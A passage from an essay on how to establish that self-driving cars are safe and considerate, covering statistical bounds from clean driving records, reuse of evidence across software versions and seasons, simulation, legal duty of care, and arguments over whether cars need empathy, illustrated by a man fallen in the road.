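School buses are an easier case than the fallen man, because the situation is familiar, the rule is clear and the car either obeys it or doesn't. Suppose a fleet has met n stopped school buses without a violation. If the chance of a violation is p each time and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the violation rate p is the value at which the chance of n clean encounters, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. This gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 clean encounters, the violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean encounters. One violation raises the number of encounters needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

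The 95% confidence level measures how hard the test would be for a bad car to pass, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If the car's failure rate were above the bound, it would complete a run this long without failure at most 5% of the time. The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that the rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on how confident the assessors were before the test.

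Assessors can seldom justify a complete set of prior probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues ask them for only a little, such as "we are 80% confident that the rate is below some target". The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement. For a clean record, the assessors' confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

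where ε is the target and θ is their confidence beforehand that the car meets it. If engineers are 80% confident that the car passes a stopped bus at most once in 100,000 encounters, they need about 17,000 clean encounters to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. If they start out only 50% confident, they need about 33,000. Good evidence about the design can therefore replace a lot of driving, but so can overconfidence.

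Both calculations assume the failure rate is constant and the encounters are independent, but real encounters often involve the same buses at the same stops every morning. If 29,700 of the 30,000 encounters took place in clear daylight and 300 in fog, the record is strong evidence about clear daylight, but the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is still 1%.

The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure, because four errors in 50,000 decisions might be four needless waits behind a parked bus or four drives past children. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records without this detail can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Successes can also be ambiguous, because when a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the log doesn't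 show whether it needed to brake. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and their estimate depends on the model they use.

### New software and new streets

A car's driving record is evidence about one version of its software on particular roads. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version, and every new version needs some road testing. In 2025, a routine software release led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. A fleet that met 500 stopped school buses a week would need 60 weeks to collect 30,000 encounters. If the company released new software every six weeks, each version would meet only 3,000 buses, enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

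Most releases leave most behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it an assessor can safely keep. In their example, a car with unchanged software stays in the same city as the seasons change from autumn and winter to spring and summer. Difficult conditions fall from 14% of driving situations to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as before. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter situations count as about 120 clean summer ones.

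Old evidence also adds less as it accumulates. If the car handles 200 summer situations without a failure and there are no winter ones, the assessor can be at least 84% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to 90%, but more winter situations then add little, because the assessor's assumptions limit how much winter driving can show about summer driving.

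This is a favourable example, since the car stayed the same and the driving became easier. A company that installs new software and moves from Phoenix to a snowy city could presumably carry over less of its record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work, so the figure of 120 per 1,000 can't be assumed to apply generally. Considerate driving may also transfer less well than safe driving. A car that has merged smoothly only where drivers take turns has no record of merging where they creep forward until somebody gives in.

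### What simulation and proofs can add

Simulation helps most with situations that are rare but easy to imagine. Suppose a parked lorry hides the school bus's stop arm in one encounter out of 1,000. A fleet with 30,000 encounters would meet this about 30 times, but engineers can simulate it 3,000 times in an afternoon. If the car never drives past the bus in those simulations, its violation rate in that situation is probably below one in 1,000. Since the situation comes up once in 1,000 encounters, it should add at most about one violation per million encounters.

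The accuracy of that sum depends on the simulator and on the estimate of how often lorries get in the way. Simulation lets engineers run many more trials of a situation they have thought of, such as the lorry, but it doesn't supply situations that nobody has imagined, such as, perhaps, a man lying in the road.

A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has tested. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a set of rules about following and sideways distances and how to respond when someone comes too close. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that driving would be free of collisions if everyone followed these rules. The car must also try to avoid people who break them, provided this doesn't bring it too close to somebody else.

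A proof that the car will brake for anyone it detects doesn't cover a person it fails to detect. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't yet prove in general that learned driving software is correct. They suggest relying on a much simpler safety system beside it, which engineers could verify by conventional methods but which might only be able to stop the car. Such a system might well keep the car from running over the fallen man. Proving that the car would also shield him and call for help is harder, because engineers would first have to define, in terms a computer can check, when somebody needs help.

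### Is copying people a way to learn ethics?

If a cloned policy has no relevant demonstration, its response to the fallen man depends on which of its examples the scene most resembles. If the closest examples show drivers steering round bags and branches, the car will probably go round him. If they show drivers waiting for pedestrians to cross, it will stop and wait for him to move, but neither response gets him help.

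Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, object in principle to learning ethics this way. They mainly criticize the Moral Machine, an online experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should hit when it couldn't avoid everyone. They argue that this reduces ethics to imitating the majority, whereas critical thinking begins with refusing to conform, and that no parent would accept a school that taught children to do whatever most people do.

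They support this with an argument about bias. Nearly everyone agrees that a machine shouldn't copy people's prejudices, even if most people share them, so what is right can't simply be what the majority does. Choosing whom to copy raises the same problem. If researchers leave sadists out of a survey, they are using a moral standard that can't have come from the survey.

The argument is sound, but it applies less directly to driving than to the Moral Machine, because developers don't have to copy the majority. They can choose careful drivers, weight the good examples or train on ratings, and each of these applies the kind of prior standard that Génova and colleagues have in mind. A car can then learn by imitation a standard that people have chosen for other reasons. The objection matters for the fallen man because his case calls for judgement about the standard's purpose, and copying teaches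 the car only what drivers did when they applied the standard in other situations.

Génova and colleagues are not much more hopeful about programmed ethics. They say any such system has to recognise who deserves protection, foresee the results of its actions and judge them, all of which is difficult when there is a dark shape on the road at dusk. They accept that robots may learn to do the right thing, and that it is important that they do, but deny that this would amount to being good. For them, being good means aspiring to be a good person and responding to each individual as someone new. A pedestrian could reasonably be satisfied with a car that does the right thing without being good in this sense.

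### The duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University and one of D'Amato's co-authors, thinks the law already contains much of the answer. He explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the work began with Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of whether an automated car should ever break it. D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a social contract made up of traffic rules, court decisions and the duty of care that road users owe each other.

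Under one proposal, the car follows three rules, in order of priority: keep its duty of care to every road user, avoid harm, and obey the traffic code. It may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and obeying would do more harm. Even then, it must not endanger someone else. For example, it may cross a solid line to miss a pedestrian, but not if that puts it in front of an oncoming cyclist.

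This view handles the first half of the fallen man's case well, because the duty is general and applies to him even though no demonstration does. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which American states base their traffic laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting "any pedestrian", and California's standard jury instructions require drivers to keep a lookout and control their speed. A developer who took these duties seriously would make the car slow down for an unidentified shape before the car had worked out what it was.

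The second half is harder, because a duty to avoid hitting someone doesn't include a duty to help him. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, explains that American common law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. The exceptions include people who caused the danger, those with a special relationship to the victim, such as parents, and those under contract, such as lifeguards. If the same standard applied to cars, one that steered carefully round the man and drove off would probably have met its legal duty. But many countries in Europe and Latin America punish people who fail to give aid, so the same car might be breaking the law there.

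D'Amato and colleagues write that their principles leave "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". That is fairly convincing for collisions, though juries still decide after the event what was reasonable, and few traffic cases reach the appeal courts whose rulings developers could use. In a later talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes similarly argues that the duty of care already settles how safe is safe enough. But it settles only safety, so an American developer who wants the car to stop and help needs another reason.

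### Law plus the owner's choice

One possible source of guidance is the car's owner. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, agree that watching people teaches a machine what is common rather than what is ethical, but they conclude that cars have little need for ethics. They argue that society has already made the important decisions collectively and written them into law, which the car only has to obey. They leave everything else, such as whether to stop and help stranded motorists, to personal choice.

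Since few people change default settings, Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers the owner's values from their behaviour and passes them on to the car. If the owner buys recycled paper and donates to environmental groups, the car might switch off its engine at stops. The law would set the minimum care that a car must take around pedestrians, and the bot would determine how much more it takes.

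This suits choices that mostly affect the owner. But the fallen man's chances then depend on whose car comes along, and in a driverless taxi the "owner" is a company. Etzioni and Etzioni would answer that society leaves people free only where it has judged the possible harm to be insignificant. But American law leaves people free to walk past a drowning stranger, where the harm is plainly significant, so the absence of a legal duty is weak evidence that a choice does little harm.

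They accept that neither law nor the bot will cover once-in-a-million-miles events. When someone is bound to get hurt, they would let the car choose at random, have insurance compensate the victim, and update the rules if the situation recurred. The case of the fallen man doesn't fit this either, because the car can stop. Their best suggestion for him is to update the rules, since legislators could require driverless cars to stop and call for help. The desired conduct would then be a rule, which is easier to check than a value inferred from a person's purchases.

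### Learning the norms behind the rules

Kuipers (2016) argues in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* that robots that act in society need its norms and ways to learn them, because when everyone pursues only their own reward, they can all end up worse off, as when farmers overgraze a shared field. Norms prevent this. If people could drive anywhere on the road, they would all have to drive slowly, but when everyone keeps to the same side, they can all drive faster and more safely.

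His design borrows from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and works at several speeds. At the fastest, the robot responds to a situation by matching it to patterns. One of these patterns, for care and harm, is triggered when a person goes from well to distressed. How closely a scene matches the pattern can serve as a reward, so the robot can learn by trial and error what to do about it. Slower reasoning explains and justifies the response. An even slower process lets robots and people influence one another's judgements through example and argument, as people already do with each other.

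Of the positions so far, this one could help the fallen man most. The pattern concerns people in distress rather than traffic, so a car could learn it from falls in kitchens and playgrounds and apply it to a fall in the road. In 2016 Kuipers considered this kind of visual recognition beyond the state of the art but expected substantial progress within a decade. Waymo already uses models that combine images and language to interpret unusual scenes, so recognising that a man has fallen now seems much easier than deciding what the car should do next.

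Kuipers also wants the car to show other people that it is trustworthy. On a narrow street with parked cars, it should slow down visibly wherever someone might step out, long before anyone does. If a collision still happens, the community is more likely to accept that it was unavoidable. Near the fallen man, early braking and hazard lights would also show this by warning the drivers behind and letting him know that he has been seen. But a car that learned its norms in a city where people hurry past strangers might hurry past them too.

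### Does a car have to feel something?

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argued in *Science Robotics* that copied behaviour is not enough. Their article, *Preventing antisocial robots*, criticises work on artificial empathy for focusing on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses while neglecting feeling. They compare the result to a sociopath, who can learn to say the right things without caring what happens to anyone. They argue that a machine needs something like vulnerability of its own to prevent harm, so that it can share in other people's vulnerability.

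In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Jonas Kaplan points out that a flexible system will be able to do harmful things nobody anticipated, so developers can't guard every decision in advance. Damasio proposes building a machine that acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Developers would give it internal variables that represent its own health, which it would try to keep in balance. Harming someone would disturb that balance. A car built this way would treat a man's fall as a disturbance to correct, even if nobody had shown it what to do.

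*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) provides some experimental support. Yoshida and Man trained simulated agents to look after their own internal state in three simple environments. The agents helped a partner when its distress also worsened their own state, but not when they could only observe the partner's state.

That result isn't very surprising, because training gives an agent no incentive to do what its reward leaves out. Linking the two states supplies that incentive, but a penalty like Sun and colleagues' courtesy term would too, and it wouldn't imply that the car feels anything. The experiment is good evidence that an agent must give weight to others as well as understand them, but it doesn't show that this weight must come from feeling.

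The agents could also learn to infer a partner's state from its outward signs by assuming that the partner was built roughly as they were. A car has little in common with a person, so it could not reliably use its own states, such as a low battery, to infer that an old man on the ground has a broken hip.

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, likens AI systems to psychopaths because both lack moral emotions and pursue their goals rationally, but she stresses that the likeness isn't literal, since AI systems aren't known to be conscious or able to suffer. She also reports that psychopaths seem not to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. A driving policy trained on penalty points might similarly treat crossing a lane marking and hitting a person as differing only in degree. Engineers can correct that without giving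 the car emotions, by ranking safety strictly above lane markings.

Making cars vulnerable could create a moral problem of its own. *Artificial consciousness*, a 2023 review, describes the hypothesis that robots can treat people ethically only if they can empathise, and an attempt to simulate pain in a robot for this purpose. It also reports a call to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. If a car had to be able to suffer in order to be considerate, it would be troubling to build thousands of them to make merging more pleasant.

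### Dependable behaviour, whatever lies behind it

The simplest reply to the empathy argument is that other road users need to be able to depend on what the car does. The fallen man can't inspect a human driver's motives either. In their "Drivership" framework, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues likewise judge driving by people's expectations of behaviour.

Surveys offer modest support. The United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2021) asked people about an imagined case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody else sees it. Respondents cared strongly that the car should stop, call the police and record the scene, all of which it can do without feeling anything. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven participants (8.3%) volunteered that they wanted a robot to understand people's feelings without having any itself. That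 is very few people, but it shows that the combination makes sense to some of those who would live with such machines.

Nerantzi's account of empathy helps to explain why a car might stay considerate in new situations. Psychologists usually divide empathy into understanding someone's state, sharing it and being motivated to respond. The argument is that a car needs the understanding and some equivalent of the motivation, but not the sharing. Damasio and his colleagues doubt that understanding and motivation are dependable without shared feeling. Nobody has built a car with feelings, so there is no evidence from the road either way.

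A middle position is to check whether the car responds to the right reasons. Suryana and colleagues apply a condition called tracking, which says that an automated vehicle's behaviour should align with human reasons. Engineers can test this by changing one thing at a time. If the shape in the road is a coat, the car should go round it. If it is a man, the car should stop, and once he gets up and reaches the pavement, it should drive on. A car that stopped in all three cases would have stopped for the man for the wrong reason, and would probably fail someone else later. Tracking doesn't require the car to care, but it requires more than a good record because it concerns what the car would have done if the facts had been different.

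Encounters with 30,000 school buses do little to show that the behaviour is dependable in new situations, because they are all examples of one kind of situation. To test that, each new kind of situation counts as one trial. Developers could keep some kinds out of the training data, such as a fallen person, an escaped horse or a wedding party in the road, and then test the car on them in simulation and with dummies on a track. If it handled 30 such kinds well, the 3/n rule would put the share of new kinds it mishandles below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 kinds.

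Even this test would be valid only if the kinds of situation chosen resembled the surprises on real streets, and people can't choose a fair sample of things they haven't thought of. Developers would also have to keep inventing new kinds. Once engineers retrain a car because it drove round the dummy of a fallen man, that situation is no longer unfamiliar to the car, and the next test has to use a different one.
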